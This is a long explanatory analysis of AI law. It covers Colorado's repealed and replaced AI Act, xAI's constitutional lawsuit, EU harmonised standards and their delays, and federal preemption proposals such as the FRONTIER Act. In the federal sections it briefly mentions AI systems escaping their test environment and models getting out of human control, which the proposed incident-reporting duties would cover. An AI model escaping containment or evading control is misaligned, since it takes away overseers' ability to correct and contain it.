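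Under Colorado's Act, the latest version of NIST's framework counted towards the affirmative defence however weak it became, provided the company also complied with ISO/IEC 42001. Any other framework had to be at least substantially equivalent to the Act's own requirements. Relying on NIST's latest version is a practical concern as well as a constitutional one, since the White House has already told NIST to delete some subjects from its framework. A state that refers to the latest version accepts such changes in advance, even if its legislators would have voted against them.

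### The European Union's version

The EU uses a rebuttable presumption on a much larger scale. Its AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. These requirements cover areas including data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, and European standards bodies are supposed to supply the technical detail.

The process has four steps:

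1. The European Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write a standard that covers particular requirements.
2. Their committees draft it and approve it.
3. The Commission checks the result and publishes a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*. The text is then a harmonised standard.
4. Regulators presume that a system which follows the standard meets the requirements that the standard covers.

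Following a harmonised standard is voluntary. A provider (the AI Act's term for a developer that puts a system on the market) may show that it meets the requirements in some other way, but it then has to prove full compliance itself. If it follows the standard, a regulator that disagrees has to show what is wrong. For some biometric systems, following harmonised standards also lets a provider assess its own product instead of paying an outside body to assess it.

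The third step deals with much of the delegation problem, because a standards committee can't change the legal effect of its text on its own. The Commission cites a particular edition, and a revised edition gives no presumption until the Commission cites that one too. The reference is fixed, but officials can update it without new legislation. This is slower than Texas's approach. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's highest court held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law even though a private body wrote it.

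### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate isn't enough

CEN has adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, but that does not give companies certified to it the presumption of conformity. A European standard becomes a harmonised standard for the AI Act only when the Commission cites it for that purpose.

The AI Act also regulates products, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organization manages AI. Each high-risk system must meet the Act's requirements for protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. An employer could buy hiring software from a certified company and still get a product that keeps inadequate logs or gives users no practical way to overrule it.

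The AI Act does require providers to have a quality management system, which is closer to what ISO/IEC 42001 covers. But that system must include procedures specific to the Act, such as those for reporting serious incidents to regulators, so the European committee drafted a separate standard, prEN 18286. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could reuse much of its work on document control, training and internal audits, but it would have to add the procedures specific to the Act.

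### A law that had to wait for its standards

In May 2023, the Commission asked for the AI Act's standards by the end of April 2025, but the committees writing them missed the deadline. Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and companies complained that they would have to comply before anyone had told them in detail how to.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed, in its Digital Omnibus package, that the duties start once standards or other support were ready, or at final deadlines if they were not. The EU's legislators preferred certainty and made those deadlines the fixed start dates. They reached a political agreement in May 2026, and the amendment came into force in July.

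| Type of high-risk system | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems used for sensitive purposes, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

Late standards were only one cause of the delay. Many companies and some governments wanted a lighter law anyway, and several member states had been slow to appoint regulators. The AI Act lets the Commission write technical specifications itself when suitable standards are missing, so legislators did not have to move the dates. But the missing standards gave supporters of a delay an argument that even people who liked the Act found hard to answer.

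Relying on a standard may not fully protect a company from changes in the law, because late standards can help cause those changes. The EU passed a binding statute with large fines, but delays in a few technical committees helped to postpone its main duties by a year or more. The postponement reduced demand for the standards, since a company that had planned to comply by August 2026 could now put off the expense. The EU could also amend the new dates, and as in the worked example of the safety control, a company that expects the rules to change again may gain by waiting.

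## Repeal and litigation: what happened to Colorado's AI law

The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems once, but within nine months Colorado postponed its AI Act, agreed in court not to enforce it, and passed a replacement. Each of these events has a different effect on what a company must do, though headlines tend to call a law "blocked" or "dead" after any of them.

| Event | What happens to a company's duty | Can the state punish violations from that period later? | Who can reverse it |
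|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | It starts later | No, since there is nothing yet to violate | The legislature |
| Amendment | It changes from a set date | Usually, under the wording in force at the time | The legislature |
| Repeal | It ends on a set date | Often, if the violation came before that date | The legislature, by passing a new law |
| Court order against enforcement | It stays in the statute, but officials can't act on it | That depends on the order | The same court or a higher one |
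| Promise not to enforce | Nothing | Yes, if officials change their minds | The official or a successor |

Under Colorado's general rules on statutes, repealing a law doesn't normally cancel penalties that a company has already incurred under it. A promise not to enforce the law changes the least, because the company still has to obey it. If the company has signed a contract to comply with "all applicable laws", the contract still covers that law too.

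### From signing to replacement

Governor Jared Polis expressed "reservations" when he signed Senate Bill 24-205, the original Act, in May 2024, according to xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which began the lawsuit against the Act. Within a month, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, announced that they wanted to revise it. A year later, Polis and Weiser asked legislators to delay it until January 2027.

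Legislators met in a special session in August 2025 but could not agree on amendments. They instead postponed the law's start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026, as Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025) explains.

xAI sued on 9 April 2026. The Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side on 24 April, and Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) describes this as the Trump administration's first litigation against state AI regulation. The two sides then jointly asked the court to suspend the case, and a judge agreed on 27 April. Legislators introduced a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 1 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

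The lawsuit probably added some pressure, since nobody had introduced an amending bill that session when xAI sued. But according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*, the replacement reflected recommendations from a working group that Polis had convened the previous autumn. Legislators would have had to act soon anyway, because the law was due to take effect in June and their session ended in mid-May. Rodriguez sponsored the replacement too. The episode is therefore weak evidence that suing a state gets its AI law repealed.

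### Did a court block the Act?

Accounts of the April order differ. McDermott says it blocked the state from enforcing the Act, and Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, calls it a temporary restraining order. MLex's *Colorado AG's agreement to pause enforcement of state AI law* (2026) reports that a judge approved a pause the attorney general had already agreed to.

MLex is right about how the order came about. In *Minute Order* (2026), Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung of the US District Court for the District of Colorado granted the parties' joint motion because a pause would save them money and would not hurt xAI, outsiders or the public. He did not consider whether xAI was likely to win, which a court must do before issuing a temporary restraining order, so the order is not evidence that the Act was unconstitutional.

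It is still much more than a private agreement, because Weiser can't withdraw from it on his own and it protects every company, although only xAI sued. It bars him from investigating or penalising any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned request for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues. Protection depends on when the violation occurred, so a company that broke the law during this period appears to be permanently safe.

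The order also covers any replacement that legislators enacted in the same session, so it limits enforcement of SB 26-189. xAI has 28 days after the attorney general adopts final rules to file its request. If he adopted them on 18 December 2026 and the court ruled on 1 April 2027, the state could penalise only violations after 15 April, although the new Act takes effect on 1 January. So far the lawsuit has postponed the penalties but not the start date, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that it could delay the new Act.

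Weiser has made promises that go beyond the order. In a letter accompanying his October draft rules, he said he would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapted. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, Crenshaw (2026) objected that such a statement does not bind later enforcement decisions. The objection is a good one because Weiser's term ends in January 2027 and his successor can ignore the letter. The court order will still bind the successor, since xAI sued Weiser in his official capacity.

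### Six months with the old Act still in the statute book

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its clause repealing the original Act has no earlier date. On a literal reading, the original duties began on 30 June 2026 and last until the end of the year, with nobody enforcing them. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) calls the original Act "never implemented", which fairly describes what happened in practice.

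The attorney general's draft rules fit this reading. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), published in August, cites a rulemaking power "as enacted by SB24-205", which would be odd if the repeal had already taken effect. The new Act has its own general rulemaking power, but it doesn't start until January. Legislators gave the neighbouring clause, on adding parties to lawsuits, an earlier start date, perhaps because someone misnumbered the reference.

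This made little practical difference. Only the attorney general could enforce the original Act, and he confirmed that he would not do so over the summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. It could still matter to a company whose customer asks whether it complied with Colorado law in the autumn of 2026. If the company had stopped work on its risk programme in May, it might have to answer that it had not complied, but that the state couldn't punish it.

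### What the new Act dropped and kept

| Duty or protection | SB 24-205 | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination | Developers and deployers | None |
| Risk-management programme | Most deployers | None |
| Yearly impact assessment | Most deployers | None |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Developers and deployers | None |
| Information for deployers from developers | Yes, including how the developer tested for bias | Yes, on uses, training data, limitations and important updates |
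| Notice before a decision | Yes | Yes, though a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation after an unfavourable decision | Yes, with the main reasons | Yes, within 30 days, with the role the technology played |
| Correction of personal data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review | Where technically feasible | Where "commercially reasonable" |
| Records | Deployers keep impact assessments | Developers and deployers keep proof of compliance for three years |
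| Legal credit for following NIST or ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes | None |
| Time to fix a violation | No general right | Usually 60 days after notice, until 2030 |

Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* lists the duty of care, risk programmes and impact assessments among the original Act's most controversial parts. These were the parts that required companies to look for problems before anyone complained.

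Suppose an employer's hiring software ranks a 58-year-old applicant near the bottom. The original Act would have required the employer to assess the software each year for discrimination, and the employer might have discovered that it ranked most older applicants low. Under the new Act, the applicant learns that software played a part in the rejection, can correct a mistake in the data and can ask for a human to reconsider. The applicant does not learn how the software treats other people of the same age, and cannot correct the score itself because the right of correction excludes opinions, predictions and scores.

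The human review could still help this applicant, because the reviewer must have authority to overrule the decision, must look at the relevant evidence, and must not simply defer to the software. But an employer with 10,000 applicants could argue that reviewing more than a few of them is not "commercially reasonable."

The new Act is broader than the old one in some respects. As Zweifel-Keegan notes, it applies to organisations of any size, including nonprofits, whereas the original exempted many employers with fewer than 50 staff from its most demanding duties. It also has large gaps. It exempts most healthcare providers in Colorado except when they make employment decisions, and it treats insurers already covered by a state law on algorithms as compliant in their insurance business.

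The new Act leaves Colorado's ordinary discrimination law in place and makes liability under it somewhat harder to avoid. A court can hold both the developer and the deployer liable for a discriminatory decision and divide the fault between them. A developer generally can't use a contract to make the deployer pay the developer's share. Complying with the Act is no defence to a discrimination claim, so a company still has a reason to test for bias even though the Act no longer requires it. That reason is weaker than a direct duty because it depends on rejected applicants suspecting discrimination and being able to prove it.

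### The rules that will decide how much the new Act requires

The attorney general must adopt rules on explanations and consumer rights by 1 January 2027. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, his office filed a first draft on 11 August and accepted comments until at least 26 October, the date of the public hearing. He issued a revised draft on 6 October. No final version seems to have appeared by early December.

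The most important dispute is over when software "materially influences" a decision, because the Act's duties depend on that test. Under the statute, software does this only if its output is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome. The October draft presumes material influence whenever the output concerns the person, the decision-maker looked at it, and the decision matched it. Crenshaw objects that a reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as the software would trigger the presumption. It would, but an employer can rebut the presumption by showing that the reviewer examined substantial information independently. Without some presumption, an employer could avoid the Act by having someone click "approve" on every ranking, and the state would have to prove what that person was thinking.

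The draft would also require companies to name the sources of the personal data they used, such as particular data brokers, and to give people their scores on request. The Chamber wants companies to disclose only categories of data and to have at least 12 months to comply after the final rules appear. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that other business groups also asked for more time at the hearing. EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules. A company designing its notices in December 2026 knows the statute but not how much detail the state will expect.

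### The free-speech argument

xAI filed six constitutional claims against the original Act, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* records. Its main argument is that Colorado was trying to change what Grok, its chatbot, tells people. xAI compares training a model to editing, and claims that the duty of care would have required "redesigning, retraining, or constraining the Grok model". It also objects that the Act's definition of algorithmic discrimination left out efforts to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". In xAI's view, the state had taken a side in a political dispute and was forcing companies to follow it.

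Courts apply strict scrutiny to laws that regulate speech because of its content or viewpoint. The state must then prove that the law is the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling goal, and few laws meet this standard.

Colorado hasn't had to answer the complaint, because the April order suspended the deadlines, but earlier cases suggest a reply. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court explained that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can make an employer take down a "White Applicants Only" sign without being a regulation of speech, because the ban is aimed at conduct and affects speech only incidentally. A score that determines who gets an interview looks more like part of the hiring decision than like a newspaper column. The reply is weaker against the developer of a general chatbot, because the same model may both rank CVs and discuss politics.

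xAI separately challenged the duty to publish how it manages the risk of discrimination. States have more freedom to require businesses to disclose facts. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts readily uphold such duties in commercial settings if the information is purely factual and uncontroversial. xAI argues that this rule covers only misleading advertising, and that statements about bias are controversial anyway because researchers disagree about how to measure it.

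*NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) gives xAI some support. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, challenged a California law requiring companies to assess whether their services could expose children to harmful content and to plan how to reduce that risk. A federal appeals court kept the requirement blocked because it made companies give the state opinions about harmful speech and pushed them to restrict that speech. But the judges indicated that a state might lawfully make companies measure and report other kinds of risk. An assessment of whether software rejects older applicants seems closer to what the judges would allow. The decision doesn't bind courts in Colorado, which is in a different federal circuit.

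xAI also used the industry's voluntary work as an argument against the law. AI laboratories such as Anthropic already publish studies of bias, it pointed out, so Colorado had no compelling need to require more. If courts accepted this, a voluntary practice could prevent the passage of a law that would keep the practice going when companies lost interest in it. The obvious answer is that a company can stop publishing at any time. xAI's example from its own work is also a poor substitute, because it concerns tests of whether Grok tells users what they want to hear, which have little to do with hiring or lending.

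### Equal protection

The Justice Department argued that the Act violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection because it made companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between races and sexes, while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. A developer worried about penalties might adjust its model by race to even out the results, in which case the government would have pushed it into treating people differently because of their race.

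Much of this argument would apply equally to older laws. Since *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), federal employment law has forbidden some hiring practices that disadvantage a racial group without good reason, even if the employer didn't intend the disadvantage. Congress wrote the rule into statute in 1991. In 2015 the Supreme Court accepted similar claims under the Fair Housing Act, though it warned against remedies that amount to racial quotas. The Colorado law's definition of algorithmic discrimination also covered only "unlawful" differences in treatment or impact.

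The diversity exemption was harder to defend. Colorado could have argued that it only kept certain programmes from violating the Act, and that nothing in the Act required a company to run one. But the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions in 2023, and a court might have seen the exemption as official encouragement of something similar. The state could have deleted the exemption and kept the risk programmes and impact assessments.

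### Interstate commerce

Courts read the Constitution's Commerce Clause as limiting state laws that burden trade between states. xAI, which has no offices in Colorado, argued that the Act regulated business outside the state. It gave the hypothetical example of a healthcare company in another state that buys Grok from xAI and uses it for a decision about one Colorado resident.

*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) makes this argument difficult. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens, wherever the farm was. California produces little pork, so most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere, who complained that they would have to change how they raised pigs for the whole country. The Supreme Court rejected their challenge, holding that a state law isn't automatically invalid because it has large effects in other states, and that this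 doctrine is mainly concerned with favouritism towards local businesses. A developer that trains one model for the whole country is in much the same position as the pig farmers, and Colorado's law treated local and outside developers alike.

xAI relied on a footnote in *Ross* that distinguishes laws directly regulating transactions with no connection to the state. Colorado's Act applied only to companies doing business there and protected only its residents, so most cases had some connection. The argument is stronger for a Coloradan who lives in Boston for a year and applies for a flat there. A court could deal with that by exempting such cases and leaving the rest of the Act in force.

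xAI could also ask the court to weigh the law's burden against its local benefits, under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). A state law fails this test only if the burden is clearly excessive, and the justices in *Ross* disagreed about whether judges can sensibly compare such different things at all. Of the three main arguments, this one looks the least likely to succeed.

### What is left of the lawsuit

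*Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the case was still pending in October. The replacement law removes the provisions that xAI's most promising claims targeted, including the duty of care and the diversity exemption. It also covers only homes in Colorado, so it would not apply to the Boston flat.

xAI could still object to the notices and explanations, but they consist mostly of facts about how a company used its software. It may also struggle to show that the new Act harms it. General chatbots are exempt if nobody markets or configures them for decisions about jobs, loans and the like, and if their terms of use forbid such decisions. xAI could take the consumer version of Grok out of the Act by changing its terms, though it would lose the exemption for any version it sold to employers for screening applicants.

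### Rulings on other state laws

Only a few courts have ruled on state AI laws so far, but their decisions and two earlier ones about online platforms follow a rough pattern.

| Duty | State | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep deceptive AI-made election content off the internet | California | A federal judge struck down two laws in August 2025 |
| Report how a platform treats hate speech and disinformation | California | An appeals court ordered the main provisions blocked in 2024 |
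| Assess and reduce children's exposure to harmful content | California | An appeals court kept the duty blocked in 2024 |
| Tell shoppers that an algorithm used their data to set a price | New York | A federal judge dismissed the challenge in October 2025 |
| Publish a summary of a model's training data | California | A federal judge refused to block the law; xAI appealed |

The judge in the election cases struck down one law for violating free speech and the other for conflicting with Section 230, a 1996 federal statute that shields websites from liability for what their users post. A state law can therefore be struck down for conflicting with a federal law that has nothing to do with AI.

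xAI brought the training-data case too. The California law has required developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data since January 2026, and xAI argued that this exposed its trade secrets and compelled it to speak. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reported in the spring of 2026 that xAI's appeal was pending. A refusal to block a law early in a case doesn't settle whether the law is constitutional, but xAI had to comply in the meantime. In Colorado, where the attorney general agreed to a pause, it did not have to fear a penalty.

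### Which duties are most exposed

Duties that control what a model or platform may express are the most exposed to a constitutional challenge, especially if the legislature favours one side of a political dispute. Duties to publish an opinion on a contested subject are the next most exposed, since xAI can plausibly describe a statement about fairness as an opinion. Duties to give a plain notice are safer, as the New York pricing case suggests. Ordinary bans on discrimination are probably safer still, because courts have long treated them as rules about conduct.

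SB 53's duty to publish a safety framework is somewhere in the middle. A company has to describe how it tests for dangers such as help with biological weapons, and the court that decided *NetChoice v. Bonta* also covers California. A description of a product's physical dangers looks more like the risk reporting that those judges seemed willing to allow. A developer could argue that its model's answers are speech and that the state is making it judge which ones are harmful. But that argument hardly applies to the theft of model weights or to models that escape human control, which a framework also covers.

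The main threat to the most demanding duties in Colorado's AI law came from the legislature rather than from lawsuits. Legislators removed the risk programmes and impact assessments before any court had ruled on them, after two years of complaints about cost from the governor and businesses. A legislature could protect an impact assessment against a free-speech challenge by limiting it to measurable outcomes, such as the share of older applicants whom the software rejects. But that would not make the assessment cheaper, so a future legislature might still repeal it.

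## Federal preemption: floors, ceilings and pressure without a statute

Colorado's legislature could undo only its own AI law, but Congress could displace the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois at once. The effect would depend on the kind of preemption Congress chose.

Express preemption can be narrow. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 bars state laws on airlines' "rates, routes, or services", but states kept their laws on damaged luggage and airport zoning, as Bullock (2025) notes in *AI Federalism*. Courts have held that the Atomic Energy Act leaves states no room to regulate the construction and operation of nuclear plants (field preemption), though many other state rules still apply to those plants. No federal AI statute is close to broad enough to preempt a whole field of state law.

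In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected a state-law claim that Honda should have fitted an airbag. Federal rules had deliberately let carmakers choose between safety devices, and the claim would have obstructed that policy (conflict preemption). The federal statute's savings clause preserved some state law, but the Court held that it did not protect a claim that conflicted with federal policy.

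Congress is mostly debating express preemption and whether to set a floor or a ceiling. It could also pass a moratorium, which would bar states from regulating for a set period and would not have to replace state duties with federal ones.

### The moratorium that failed

The ten-year moratorium that the House passed in 2025 covered almost any state law on AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, and imposed no federal safety duties. Senators tried to save it by calling it a "temporary pause", exempting laws that apply to everyone, and tying it to new broadband money. A revision by Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz shortened it to five years and added exceptions, including for laws protecting children and artists. The consumer group Public Citizen responded in *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium ‘Revision’* (2025) that the new language "fixes nothing". Blackburn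 soon abandoned the compromise, and the Senate removed the whole provision.

The moratorium never became law, but its defeat changed the bargaining over preemption. Bullock concluded that any new attempt would have to come with real federal AI policy. That November, a last-minute effort to attach preemption to the annual defence bill also failed.

### What a president can do alone

Only a federal statute or a rule with the force of law can displace state law, so Executive Order 14365 depends on courts, agencies and state politicians to do what it can't do directly.

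The order's litigation task force can sue states, as the Justice Department already could, but only a court can block a state law. The task force's first case, in Colorado, led to an agreed pause without a ruling on the merits.

The order also told the Commerce Department to withhold some grants under a $42.45 billion broadband programme from states with "onerous" AI laws, as far as federal law allowed. This applied only to money left over after a state had paid to build its networks. Congress controls the conditions on federal grants, and in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) the Supreme Court required such conditions to be clear and related to the purpose of the spending. A developer's bioweapons tests have no obvious connection to rural internet access.

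A legally weak threat can still influence a legislature. If a state expected to receive $500 million and saw a 10 per cent chance of losing it by passing an AI law, the expected cost of passing the law would be $50 million, probably far more than the state would spend enforcing it.

A third part of the order asked the Federal Trade Commission to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers. The commission sought comments on a proposed policy statement in July 2026. The theory is that requiring a company to adjust a model's accurate output, for instance to even out results between groups, forces it to deceive its customers. This argument for conflict preemption is fairly weak, because the commission's statute has no general clause displacing state consumer law and a company could often avoid deceiving anyone by disclosing the adjustment.

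A policy statement also lacks the force of a rule. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to defer to the Food and Drug Administration's view that federal approval of a drug's label preempted state lawsuits, partly because the agency had announced that view without first inviting comments. The FTC has invited comments first. A company could cite a final statement when a state sues it, but the statement would be little help against SB 53, because that law doesn't require any model to change its answers.

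Federal officials have also put pressure on individual state bills, as in Tennessee. Such pressure has no legal force, but it can be effective because a legislator from the president's party may drop a bill rather than defend it. It also leaves no order or rule to challenge in court.

The pressure did not stop states from regulating. In June 2026, six months after Trump's warning, ABC News reported that they were increasingly doing so. New York and Illinois enacted their frontier laws after the order. Some legislators may have weakened or dropped bills because of it, but nobody has a reliable count of bills that were never introduced.

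### Safety duties in exchange for preemption

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a national AI law. They had no legal force, but legislators could see from them what the president might sign. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the administration preferred to rely on existing regulators and industry-led standards rather than create a new federal body to write AI rules. If Congress preempted state laws on these terms, a developer could no longer tie its commitments to state statutes and would have to rely largely on voluntary standards.

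Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a preemption bill. LawAI, a legal think tank, recounts that Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed after Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model. In June they published the draft Great American AI Act, which would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that it could preempt all three state frontier laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that, according to Trahan's office, the bill would also have displaced California's law on training-data summaries. Opposition also came from the right. The same article quotes Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, calling federal preemption a "non-starter".

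The two sponsors narrowed the preemption and introduced a new bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give developers several duties that are stricter than California's:

- Large developers would have to meet federal minimum requirements for their safety frameworks and hire an independent auditor every year.
- The very largest would also need a federally licensed organisation to judge whether their safeguards were adequate.
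- Developers would have to report losing control of a frontier model even if nobody was hurt.
- The secretary of commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days.

The third duty would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack, which California's law did not cover. In the press release from Rep. Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, one supporter said an AI system's escape from its test environment that week "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

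### What Section 9 would take from the states

Section 9(b) of the bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits related to those risks, and incident reporting. State attorneys general could still opt in to enforce the federal duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

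The savings clauses protect four kinds of state law:

- general laws that don't target AI developers
- rules for deployers and users, if they add no duties for developers on training, evaluating or releasing models
- laws protecting minors from harm
- rules on what AI a state government buys and how it uses it

Under the fourth exception, California could probably require any company that sells AI to state agencies to publish a safety framework, even if it could no longer require this of developers generally.

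The table applies a floor, Section 9's ceiling and the 2025 House moratorium to three existing state duties.

| State duty | Federal floor | Section 9's ceiling | 2025 moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: publish and follow a safety framework | Survives | Probably displaced | State can't enforce it |
| California: publish a summary of a model's training data | Survives | Probably survives, since its subject isn't catastrophic risk | State can't enforce it |
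| Colorado: explain an unfavourable automated decision | Survives | Survives as a rule for deployers | State can't enforce it |

The first row is marked "probably" because the word "new" is ambiguous. If it means later than the federal Act, SB 53 might survive, since its duties are already in force. If it means additional to the federal duties, California could keep any duty that matched them. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office supports neither reading, because it names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as the clause's targets. The clause also bans enforcing such laws as well as adopting them, which suggests that the sponsors meant it to cover existing ones. But a sponsor's summary isn't part of the law, and California would almost certainly argue for a narrower reading in court.

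On the sponsors' reading, the bill would also create a gap. Section 9 would apply as soon as the bill became law, but large developers would have up to a year to publish their federal frameworks. During that time, a developer could abandon its framework without breaking either state or federal frontier law. The practical effects could last longer if the federal office started slowly. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the June draft authorised $100 million a year and special hiring powers, and that the July bill dropped both.

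Section 9 would also shield more developers from state law than the new federal duties would cover. Those duties apply to developers of frontier models, trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the ban protects developers of any AI model. If a company trained a specialised biology model with a tenth of that computing power, it would have no federal duty to disclose its tests for weapons risk. No frontier law requires this of such a company today, but the ban would stop states from requiring it. The federal office could raise the computing threshold by regulation but not lower it, so more developers could fall outside the federal duties without a new vote in Congress.

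The text may leave states the much stronger power to ban the release of unreasonably dangerous models. A flat prohibition like the one in SB 1047 isn't a duty to disclose, audit or report, so Section 9(b) doesn't clearly cover it. Developers would argue that such a ban conflicts with the federal power to suspend models, and a court might agree. Still, it would be odd for Congress to bar states from requiring safety reports while leaving them room to ban releases.

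State whistleblower protections would probably survive, because they aren't among the three covered areas. That matters because the July bill has none of its own. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong post, notes that the bill lets employees report incidents confidentially but does not protect their jobs afterwards.

California could still sue OpenAI under general laws such as public nuisance, which are safer from preemption under Section 9 but not completely safe. OpenAI could argue that a court order requiring it to hire outside auditors is itself a state "order" imposing a new obligation on a developer. *Geier* would also help OpenAI, because it shows that a savings clause doesn't always protect a lawsuit that conflicts with federal policy. OpenAI's argument about the order would be harder to make against a simple fine for deceiving customers.

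### Who decides that a state law is more protective?

On 19 November 2026, after the midterm elections, Trahan called for a federal floor instead of a ceiling. Blackburn had already published a draft with a floor clause in March. Blackburn promotes the draft in *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence*, but Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) notes that it explicitly lets states enact greater protections, so rules could still differ between states.

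Someone would then have to decide whether a particular state law offered greater protection. If the statute doesn't say who decides, the question goes to the courts, and a company may wait years for an answer. Congress can reduce the uncertainty by defining the test. Federal health-privacy rules, for example, leave a conflicting state law in force if it is "more stringent", and they list what qualifies, such as giving patients more access to their own records.

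Congress can also leave the decision to an agency. Under the Clean Air Act, California may set its own vehicle-emission standards if the Environmental Protection Agency grants a waiver. California must find that its standards are, taken together, at least as protective as the federal ones, and the agency is supposed to defer to that finding unless it is arbitrary. The first Trump administration nonetheless withdrew a waiver in 2019, the Biden administration restored it in 2022, and Trump signed resolutions cancelling three other waivers in 2025. If a similar clause governed AI, a developer's duties could change with each president.

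AI laws are also harder to rank than exhaust limits, which are numerical. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, but most kinds of incident are reportable only if someone has been hurt. The federal bill doesn't require an injury for loss of control to be reportable. Neither measure is more protective in every respect, but a developer can obey both.

It would be harder to say whether a state rule was more protective than the federal one if the state required developers to publish every question and answer from their bioweapons tests. Outsiders could then judge the tests properly, but someone trying to build a weapon could use the same material. The federal bill permits redactions for public safety. The state could call its rule more protective because it was more open, and a federal official could call it dangerous for the same reason. People would disagree even more about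 a rule on bias in hiring software, since the Justice Department regards some efforts to reduce unequal outcomes as discrimination.

A well-written floor would avoid most of these disputes by preserving every state duty that a company can obey alongside the federal one. A court would then have to decide only whether the two duties were compatible, a more familiar question than which one protects people better. But developers might have to write several overlapping reports about the same event.

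### One rulebook or several

The case for uniformity is strongest for frontier developers, because they train one model for the whole country. If Illinois required a safety test that made a model worse, customers in Ohio would get the worse model too, although they can't vote in Illinois. Catastrophic risks also cross state borders, and the federal government has weapons intelligence that states lack. Even Bullock, who opposes broad preemption, thinks the federal government would ideally be the main regulator of frontier development.

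Supporters of the House bill also want to prevent a patchwork of state rules, as Ripon Advance reports in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. But frontier developers face little patchwork so far, because the three state laws are so similar. The rules for deployers vary much more, and Section 9 would leave nearly all of them in place. The bill would therefore bring uniformity mainly where the states already largely agree. It is better justified on the grounds that federal duties would be stronger, or that it would stop states from diverging later.

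Bullock uses the history of electricity regulation to argue for letting states experiment. Cities were the main regulators at first, states began to take over in 1907, and Congress began regulating interstate sales in 1935, after courts had struck down state attempts to do so. Nobody in the 1880s could have divided these powers sensibly, because power stations then had to be within a few miles of their customers. Bullock argues that Congress should preempt narrow categories of state law after learning which ones cause trouble, and suggests that even a three-year ban on state AI laws may be too long.

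Legislators have already learned from state AI laws. Colorado found its original Act too burdensome and replaced it, and the Hugging Face attack revealed a gap in California's definition of an incident. But New York and Illinois had copied that definition, so their laws had the same gap. States learn less from one another when they all adopt the same provisions. They can learn more from the Illinois audit, because other states can see whether it finds anything before they copy it.

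When several states have similar laws, a duty can survive repeal in one of them. Under a federal ceiling, the duty depends on a single law, and a new administration could weaken its regulations or enforce them less. Federal statutes are hard to repeal, though, and letting state attorneys general enforce the federal duties would give companies some reason to keep complying if federal enforcement declined. A strong federal floor backed by state laws would be the best arrangement for a developer's safety team, but it would also cost the developer the most.

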